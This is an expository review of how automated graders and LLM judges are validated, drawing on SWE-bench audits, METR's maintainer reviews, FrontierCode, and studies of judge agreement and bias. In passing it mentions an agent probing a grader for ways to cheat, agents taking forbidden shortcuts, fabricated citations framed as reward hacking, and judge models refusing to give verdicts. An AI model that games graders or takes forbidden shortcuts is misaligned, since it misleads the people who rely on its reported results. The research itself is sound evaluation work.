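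In this audit, the engineers considered weak tests the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. However, the engineers could read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have brought their final labels closer to it.

According to OpenAI, many of these faults arise because developers write the tests to check one specific change and have no reason to allow for every other way of making it.

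Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists it as archived because scores are too close to the maximum to separate new models. Claude Opus 5 led that table in September 2026 with 97%, leaving 15 of 500 problems unsolved. If the 82 faulty problems were still in the set and unchanged, the model must have passed at least 67 of them, although OpenAI had described them as extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. In that case, either the model had memorized or guessed details that the descriptions omit, or some of the problems were less broken than the auditors believed.

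### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

In its 2025 study, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's patches passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed the tests, and found that none of those four was fit to merge into the projects. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task.

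Zero out of four is a precision of 0%, but a grader with a true precision of 50% would produce that result one time in 16. The reviewers were also not maintainers of the projects and knew an AI had written the code.

METR (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI patches. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. A maintainer might still have recognised an old patch or an AI's style.

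The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated that as the most a model could be expected to reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on average. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The five models produced 265 patches that passed the tests, an average pass rate of about 56%. The maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rate was 35 points lower, or about 21%. The tests' precision, the share of passing patches that maintainers would have merged, is therefore about 21/56, or 38%, which is roughly 100 of the 265. For human patches, all of which pass the tests, precision is 68%.

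Dividing the 38% acceptance rate for passing AI patches by the 68% rate for human patches gives an adjusted estimate that 56% of the passing AI patches were fit to merge and about 44% were not. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a false-positive rate of zero, which assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the share fit to merge would be 48%. The 68% rate comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the share fit to merge between 48% and 71%.

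METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's count of 82 faulty problems, but the two studies used different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a patch that works. Many working patches are still not fit to merge, so a maintainer might have rejected them anyway. The 27 issues were also not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share of issues where the tests reject a valid patch could be as high as 19%.

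The maintainers' decisions also changed the ranking of the models. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
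| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when judged by tests but ties for last when judged by maintainers. METR found that its code quality, which the tests do not measure, was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The time horizons are rough estimates because the benchmark has a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate. Differences of two or three minutes in the last column probably mean little, but GPT-5's drop is large enough to be harder to dismiss.

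The models might have satisfied a maintainer with more attempts. Each had only one, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. All five models are also old, and METR warns that newer ones might do better. The 38% precision applies only to those models on those three projects.

### What maintainers add, and where they differ

Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. They also found patches that passed every test but failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which are functional faults that tests are supposed to catch. A maintainer's decision reflects maintainability more directly than a test result does, because maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept.

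The maintainers' decisions are still a noisy label. They rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches, although the same projects had already merged them. Most of these disagreements seem to have been about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. I calculate from METR's figures that between 57% and 58% of the passing AI patches scored at least 80%.

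 The gap between human and AI patches is therefore not only a matter of strict reviewers and small blemishes.

The gap between tests and maintainers also varied by project after METR's adjustment: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed patches for Sphinx and one for pytest, so a strict project can't be distinguished from a strict reviewer. For scikit-learn, METR divided the patches at random between two maintainers, which spread their individual tastes across the models but did not measure how often two people agree about the same patch.

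METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the models to write any. Requiring adequate tests would probably have lowered the acceptance rate further, because all four of the passing patches in the 2025 study lacked them. Because the maintainers could not run the tests themselves, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less likely to look for functional faults.

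### FrontierCode: maintainers' criteria in an automated grader

Having maintainers review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive, so Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has them write down their criteria once and lets an automated grader apply them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes this method, for which more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Other patches receive a weighted total of the criteria they meet.

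The grader combines several kinds of check:

- Ordinary tests check behaviour, and commands check that the code builds and follows formatting rules.
- The agent's own tests have to fail on the old code, which shows that they can detect the problem.
- Limits on which files and how many lines may change catch patches that stray beyond the task.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the names a patch uses. This could rescue a fix like the one for Pylint, though a careless adaptation might also let a faulty patch through.
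- A language model reads the patch and grades qualities such as readability.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method but uses 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. The best model at its launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

Cognition checked the grader mainly by trying to break it. Each task's author wrote a deliberately bad solution and tried to get it past the grader, then wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader would reject it. Devin also looked for ways to cheat. The author then wrote four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores spread out as intended. Other contributors and a Cognition researcher reviewed the task. These checks address both false acceptance and false rejection, and are more thorough than the screening behind SWE-bench Verified.

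They do not measure how often the grader agrees with maintainers about patches that models write. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a lower false-positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds. They base the figure on an analysis of agents' work and do not say who decided which verdicts were wrong. A more direct check, following METR, would be to show maintainers a sample of the graded patches without the scores and calculate the grader's precision and recall from their decisions. Outsiders cannot easily do this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI labels the earlier version "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

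Cognition has a commercial interest in the result. It decides what counts as good work for agents, and its own product, Devin, is one of the programs through which the benchmark runs models. This makes an outside check more valuable, though it is not evidence of bias.

The criteria may also be stricter than real merge decisions. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's audits found problems in the originals. Running those original changes through the grader would show how many it rejects, much as METR's human patches showed how many its maintainers rejected.

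Cognition also deliberately grades on requirements that the task description leaves unstated, which OpenAI counted as a fault in SWE-bench. The two positions are compatible if a competent developer could infer the requirement from the surrounding code, but people can disagree about what can be inferred. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical today but might differ if someone later changes the function. The task's author made this a blocker, while another maintainer might have merged the patch and mentioned the issue in a comment.

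## LLM judges tested against people

Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. The practice goes back to 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues proposed strong models such as GPT-4 "as a surrogate for humans" in comparing chatbots. They used human preferences from MT-Bench, where experts compared conversations with different chatbots, and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public voted for the better of two answers. According to *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), Zheng's group showed that strong LLM judges could approximate people's preferences in general chat, but that the order and length of the answers affected the judges' choices.

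### Agreement with human raters

Han and colleagues at NVIDIA tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained annotators had compared each answer with a correct one and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass, a judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 models did.

Correlation alone would let through a judge that ranks answers well but scores them all too low. In an example from Han and colleagues, a judge that scores 0.3 points below people has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Their second step therefore compares the judge's average kappa with the annotators:

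z = (κ(judge) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three kappas between pairs of annotators. A judge with a z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". After this step, 27 models remained, 23 of them human-like and four super-consistent.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than people do should agree with them more than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators will then agree on 82% of the questions, while a perfect judge will agree with each of them on 90%. Han and colleagues warn that this super-consistency could also come from oversimplifying hard cases.

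The pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, since σ comes from only three numbers. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.96 would let 33 models pass. The task also suited the judges, because they were given the correct answer. Nobody can supply such an answer for maintainability or harmfulness, so good results here are weak evidence that LLMs can judge those attributes.

Papers that introduce benchmarks usually include a smaller check of their own judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with the majority verdict of five experts on three tasks, using 135 items for each. The kappas were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range that pairs of experts reached with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six people each labelled 30 responses, covering 90 in total. The judge's kappa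 with them was 0.71. With so few responses, chance could easily move that figure by 0.1 in either direction.

### What an overall figure can hide

Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, tested whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct. They wrote each request in several ways. In one scenario, a researcher's training run has stopped early. In the most overt version, the user asks whether to calculate the missing results by hand and report them. In the covert version, the user asks how to write up the run so that it doesn't weaken the paper's story. In a benign version, the user asks for help reporting the run honestly.

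Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether each of 21,600 responses complied or refused. Three people independently labelled 997 of them. Against the majority of the three, the kappas were 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude Opus 4.7, but the agreement varied greatly with the wording of the request:

| Wording of the request | All three people agree | Kappa among the people | GPT-5.5 agrees with majority | Kappa, GPT-5.5 | Kappa, Claude Opus 4.7 |
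|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 0.62 | 87.5% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 0.90 | 93.0% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 0.66 | 77.7% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 0.90 | 96.5% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Benign | 98.0% | 0.84 | 99.0% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5 differed from the majority on 92 responses. Of these, 44 were answers to covert requests, which made up only a fifth of the sample. The judge gave the wrong label to more than a fifth of the answers to covert requests, but its overall kappa was still 0.857 because easier items made up most of the sample.

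The overall kappa also seems to overstate the judge's agreement with people for a second reason. Together with the overall agreement of 90.8%, it implies chance agreement of only about 36%, but two raters who choose between two labels at similar rates would agree by chance at least half the time. The likely explanation is that benign requests had their own pair of labels, so the pooled calculation used four. The judge could hardly confuse the two pairs, because its instructions differed for benign requests, yet keeping them apart raises the pooled kappa. On the misconduct requests alone, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority on 707 of 797 responses, which would give a kappa of about 0.77.

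The benchmark's main result, that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the most covert requests, depends on labels that people almost always confirmed. The 45.4% refusal rate for covert requests is less certain because the weak subgroup affects it more.

People also found the covert requests hard, which is only visible because several people labelled each response. According to *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a low kappa between a judge and one person may reflect a fault in the judge or its prompt, or a category that people can't apply consistently either, and a second person's labels are needed to tell which. The judges' kappas were about the same as the people's on the most overt requests but lower on the covert ones, even though the judges were compared with the majority label, which is easier to match than an individual's.

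Differences between categories can be much larger than this. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), LLM judges sorted 600 outputs by type of reasoning failure in two passes, and the labels matched for 71.3% of the outputs. They matched for 90.3% of the outputs with no failure, but for only 7.7% of those with unnecessary computation and none of those in which an early error spread unnoticed.

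### Whether a judge can replace one annotator

Kappa has no natural pass mark, so researchers have to decide whether 0.7 is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

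Suppose three experts, Ada, Ben and Cora, have rated 100 answers. To test the judge against Ada, a researcher checks whether Ada or the judge agrees more closely with Ben and Cora on each answer. Say the judge does better on 15 answers, Ada does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as Ada on 80% of the answers, and Ada is at least as good as the judge on 85%.

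The researcher then tests the hypothesis that the judge trails Ada by at least a margin ε. If ε is 0.2, the researcher rejects the hypothesis (p is about 0.007), and the judge "wins" even though Ada did slightly better. If ε is 0.1, the researcher can't reject it (p is about 0.2). The researcher repeats the comparison for Ben and Cora and corrects for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

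The margin represents the money and effort that a judge saves. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost the most. The test is therefore most lenient when the judge would replace the best-qualified people. This may be sensible for routine labelling, but it is harder to justify if a wrong label could do serious harm.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten data sets. With some form of prompt, at least one model passed on every data set except MT-Bench, which helped to establish LLM judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items but beat none of the three experts. Those experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time, and most items had ratings from just two of them, which makes it hard for any judge to pass.

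Results also varied within data sets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed for colour features, such as the number of colours, but the models struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border. A judge that passes on a whole data set may therefore be unsuitable for one of its questions.

The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of its 20 data sets didn't meet. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement (one minus alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, for example, the panel with the judge needs at least 0.56, with enough data to rule out a lower figure. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or 35%.

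Both tests compare the judge with a single typical annotator, so a judge that passes may not be as good as a panel's consensus. Individual experts on the Java maintainability panel often disagreed with the consensus, so a judge could do as well as the average expert and still grade many files differently from the panel.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Most of these comparisons assume that each item has one correct label and that the raters' majority vote approximates it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an item has no single correct label. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on the reader's culture, and careful raters may consider both answers reasonable.

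People and an LLM judge might agree that each of 100 borderline comments could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic. If they have to choose, people might tend to answer "not toxic" and the judge "toxic", so they would give different answers for nearly every comment. A judge that rates the comments quite differently from people could score higher just because it resolves doubtful cases in the same direction as they do.

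Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. They also showed how much the choice can matter by testing five models as judges on a public set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters had given only one answer each, so the researchers assumed various values for β, the probability that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then calculated how often each judge would make the same decision as people about whether to allow a comment.

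| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

The usual measure, agreement with the majority label, selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row, which is the right choice up to a β of 0.2. At 0.3, Claude is about a third worse than the best judge, hence the 34% loss the paper reports. Mistral Small probably rises from 6% to 100% because it flagged almost every comment, and almost every comment counts as toxic once β reaches 0.4. Nobody measured β, so the example shows how sensitive a validation can be to forced choices, but not how often researchers have picked the wrong judge.

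### Whether the human ratings are valid

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, make the more basic objection that human ratings of text often have not been shown to be valid. An LLM judge's agreement with people is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that the judge's scores correlate with another measure of the same thing, but this supports the judge only if the human ratings are valid. The paper cites a review of twenty years of such ratings, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently, if at all, and gave annotators vague instructions.

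Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a set of summaries that many researchers use to validate LLM judges. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together, and their instructions defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how LLM judges were asked to rate fluency in three later papers. One paper used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another used the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a disorder of speech. The third gave no definition. If a judge's scores correlate with the human ones after such changes, it is unclear what the two have in common. They also cite evidence that LLM judges mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a score for one may partly measure the other.

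The objection applies to the maintainability panel too. If its members gave too much weight to length, an LLM judge that matched their ratings perfectly would have a kappa of 1 and the same bias. Agreement with people is still worth measuring, because a judge that disagrees with careful raters needs other evidence in its favour. But the older theory of metric validity requires more than agreement with one other measure, and few studies of LLM judges provide more.

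### Reliability statistics that need no human labels

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers have borrowed statistics that can be calculated from a judge's verdicts alone. These come from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. Zhu (September 2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* why three of these statistics do not measure the judge's accuracy.

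Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu had decided which claims each answer would contain, and so knew the correct verdicts. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong about 4.7% of the claims. Zhu then calculated each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones. A statistic that measured the judge's accuracy should have been perfect when calculated from the correct verdicts.

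The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It came to 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. For *K* items with an average correlation of *r*, it is approximately

*Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

The ten claims had an average correlation of 0.098 with each other, which gives a KR-20 of 0.52 regardless of how good the judge is. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 tends to be low when the answers are about equally good, because there is little difference in quality to measure consistently.

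The other two statistics concern decisions to pass or fail an answer. The dependability index is a ratio of average squared distances from the pass mark. It lies between 0 and 1, so people can easily mistake it for the probability of a correct decision. Livingston-Lewis accuracy is the estimated probability that the decision would match one based on a much larger pool of possible claims. It therefore includes error from the choice of these ten claims, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

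| Claims needed to pass | Judge's true accuracy | Dependability index, judge | Dependability index, correct verdicts | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

At a pass mark of four or five, the judge's figures are better than those of error-free verdicts. The experiment used one judge and artificial answers, but the argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on either. It is less clear how many researchers make these mistakes. Zhu examined the four most closely related papers and found that none made them in exactly this form, although one treated reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model could not serve as a judge.

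Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. The judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be an obvious way to improve the judge.

### How LLM judges differ from static analysers

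A static analyser applies fixed rules, so it makes the same mistakes on a given file until someone changes the tool or its settings. An LLM judge's verdict also depends on how the prompt is written. When Omar and colleagues chose the best of five prompting techniques for each combination of model and data set, 95 of the 201 combinations passed their test, up from 71. Some of this increase may be luck, since a judge given several attempts is more likely to pass by chance.

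*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Three models and 19 students judged whether answers to 40 mathematics problems were correct. The average kappa between models and students was 0.065 when the models answered immediately and 0.481 when they could reason first. However, the researchers had selected problems on which immediate verdicts were wrong about half the time, so low agreement without reasoning was almost guaranteed. The gain would probably be smaller on a random set of problems.

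The order of two answers can also affect a judge's verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of another model, on four data sets. Stronger judges were less biased by order and length, but the bias did not disappear. Judging each pair in both orders helps to detect order bias.

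#### Changes of version

Companies replace their models often, and a new version may apply a different standard under the same name. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which two versions of Claude Opus reviewed 183 papers and two versions of Gemini reviewed 60. The acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower with the newer Claude and 53 points lower with the newer Gemini. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers, so random variation can't explain the drop.

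The fall in acceptances does not show whether the newer versions were closer to human reviewers or further from them. Upgrades also do not always change judges in the same direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version changes covered in essay scoring altered how severe the judge was. Agreement rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell between 4.5 and 4.6.

A correction formula cannot correct the results if it uses error rates from the judge's previous version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first running the new judge on a fixed set of old items. If the new judge is only harsher or more lenient by a constant amount, researchers can adjust its scores. If it ranks the items differently, they have to score everything again, and if it can no longer tell good items from bad ones, they should not use it.

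#### Preference for similar models

An LLM judge may favour text that it wrote. This bias is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for answer quality and still finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. Weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B gave its own lower scores. The bias was small, but about as large as the 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of two similar models ranks higher.

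The effect was also small in SciIntBench, where both judges assessed models from their own companies but not their own answers. GPT-5.5 labelled 0.98 percentage points more of the OpenAI models' responses as refusals than Claude Opus 4.7 did, and the difference for Anthropic's models was 0.10 points. Meguimtsop and colleagues consider this weak evidence of favouritism, which seems right. Deciding whether a response refuses a request probably depends less on taste than deciding which of two answers is better.

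#### Panels of models

Using several judges from different companies may seem to solve these problems, and it does help if their mistakes are unrelated. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, however, the panel is worth only about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. Some of these 51 may have had a faulty reference label, which would make the judges look more alike in their errors than they were. Even so, the difference is very large.

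A more varied panel is only a partial remedy. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and they still shared errors despite differences in model family, prompt style and training seed. A unanimous vote of ten models should therefore not count as ten independent opinions. Using the Dawid-Skene method to combine the models' labels would not help, because it also assumes independent errors. Human experts share errors too, but they can draw on experience that did not come from the same text.

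#### Safety judges

Tests that vary style or content suggest that safety judges handle clear surface signals better than harm that depends on context. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* also reports that agreement between judges varies by type of harm and by language. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-centred model Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a study overestimates or underestimates the number of violations.

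LLM judges sometimes give no verdict. Fanar's safety filter often refused to assess responses, particularly those that violated human rights. In SciIntBench, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no usable verdict for 3% of the responses to the most overt requests and 7% of those to the most covert ones. If researchers leave such items out, they disproportionately lose the cases that matter most in a safety evaluation.

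## Whether validation should be a condition of use

Most researchers who use LLM judges do not report checking them against people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. The share of papers with an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when it overtook the share with human ratings (43%). In 2025, 16% of papers compared an LLM judge with human ratings, about a third of those that used a judge.

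Cost does not fully explain this. In 179 of the papers, researchers collected both human and LLM ratings but did not compare them. In about three quarters of these papers, humans and LLMs rated at least one of the same qualities. The counts are approximate because a language model produced them. People agreed with it on 89% of a sample of 90 papers.

Validation is little better in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 13 of 49 studies tested their judge for any kind of bias. The median study had two human evaluators, and 13 studies had none.

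### What a typical check shows

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) used a Llama model to judge whether citations in AI-written reports supported the claims attached to them. Two people checked 100 of the model's labels. Their kappa with each other was 0.71, and the model's average kappa with them was 0.68. The paper then used the model's labels as ground truth to train and test a detector of bad citations.

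This is more than most papers do, and the judge did almost as well as the people. But kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. Suppose 25 of 100 citations are bad, roughly the share in this study's data. One judge catches 16 of them and wrongly flags two good ones, while another catches 22 and wrongly flags ten. Both have a kappa of 0.68, but the first flags 18% of the citations as bad and the second flags 32%.

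A judge can also agree closely with experts because the items are easy. *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to assess descriptions of biochemical reactions in cells. One task was to judge whether a planted error was still present. On 20 cases, the judge's agreement (alpha) with each of two experts was at least 0.9. A second task was to judge whether a description had the right molecules, direction and type of reaction. On 27 reactions, the judge's alpha with each expert ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, depending on the question, while the experts' alpha with each other ranged from 0.63 to 0.93.

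Some researchers compare two LLM judges with each other instead of with human labels, which is much weaker evidence because models share errors. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take forbidden shortcuts, two judges had a kappa of 0.87 with each other, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. The researchers describe this sample as a targeted audit of disagreements, so the judges' overall accuracy may be higher than 76%.

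### What official guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance on automated evaluations in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's ten members are governments and other bodies, including the US, the UK and the EU. The document tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to keep the judge's logs. It suggests, but does not require, using several judges or prediction-powered inference. It does not specify a sample size or a minimum level of agreement between the judge and humans. It also excludes tests of safeguards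 and of how models tend to behave, which are the basis of many safety claims.

The International Network notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements apply to the evaluation as a whole. An evaluator could reasonably infer that the grader needs validating, but would still have to decide how accurate it must be.

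*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It lists 45 questions for anyone using an LLM judge, on five cards that cover the context, the criteria, the prototype, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. The questions include whether the test set has hard cases, whether the researchers report results for separate groups, when they will re-evaluate the judge, and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all.

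Chehbouni and colleagues set no pass mark either, because what counts as "good enough" depends on the task. They warn that researchers often assume earlier studies have validated LLM judges, and use them on new tasks without checking them again. Their cards would let readers see this, but a researcher could answer all 45 questions honestly and still use a bad judge.

### Should a judge have to pass a test first?

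SonarQube's rating is a good argument for a validation gate, a rule that nobody may use a judge's labels for a purpose until the judge has passed stated tests for that purpose. The rating did worse than chance at finding the Java files that experts considered hard to maintain. A few hundred expert labels were enough to show this, but researchers had been using SonarQube's output as ground truth without this check. The 179 papers that never compared their two sets of ratings suggest that many people will skip a voluntary check even when they already have the data.

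But a gate can give false reassurance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes a preregistered gate that required 90% agreement with human labels. The judge passed by agreeing on 48 of 50 citations (96%). Always answering "real" would have scored 88%, and the judge's lead of four citations could easily be chance (p = 0.125). The 95% interval for the judge's score also extended down to 86.5%, below the pass mark. The researcher noticed the problem and labelled another 150 citations, chosen to include more fabricated ones. On these, the judge's precision and recall for fabrications were both 78%.

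The episode supports having better gates more than having none. A gate should specify a baseline, and the judge should pass only if the lower end of its interval is above that baseline.

#### Correcting the errors instead

Statisticians can offer an alternative that needs no pass mark, which is to allow any judge and correct its total using a random sample of human labels. A poor judge then widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimate. Under this rule, SonarQube's rating would have added almost no precision, but it would not have made the estimate misleading.

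For estimating an overall rate, this correction is better than requiring a judge to pass a validation threshold. Researchers don't have to decide whether a recall of 0.75 is acceptable, and the correction adapts to each system under test if they label a sample from it. However, the labeling work grows with the number of systems and subgroups, and the correction doesn't change individual labels. A threshold seems necessary when people act on those labels, as when a company blocks a user or a researcher studies the flagged files, because adjusting the total later can't undo those decisions.

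#### Exploring with an unvalidated judge

Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, and RAND, a research organisation, calls this the main constraint on evaluating language models at scale. A researcher with 50,000 transcripts may only want a judge to pick which ones to read first. If someone reads everything the judge picks out, its false alarms waste time but don't enter the results. The International Network also recommends using automated evaluations for screening, alongside periodic human review.

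Rankings can also stay the same despite a mediocre judge's errors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested whether AI systems filled in the fields of bibliography entries correctly. Exact matching settled 94% of the fields, and an LLM judge labelled the rest. A person relabelled 521 of the judge's fields and agreed with 80% of its labels. Because these fields were under 1% of the total, replacing the judge's labels with the human ones was almost certain to have little effect, and it changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The models also kept the same order when the researchers left out every field that needed the judge, which is more convincing evidence.

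That result was safe because the judge had little influence on it, but the researchers could show this only by checking. A judge as poor as SonarQube's rating can reverse a ranking. It is therefore reasonable to use an unvalidated judge to decide where to look, but a ranking that others will cite needs at least to be tested for whether the order holds without the judge. Even in a search, someone has to read a few of the transcripts the judge did not flag to find out what it missed.

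#### Validating against outcomes

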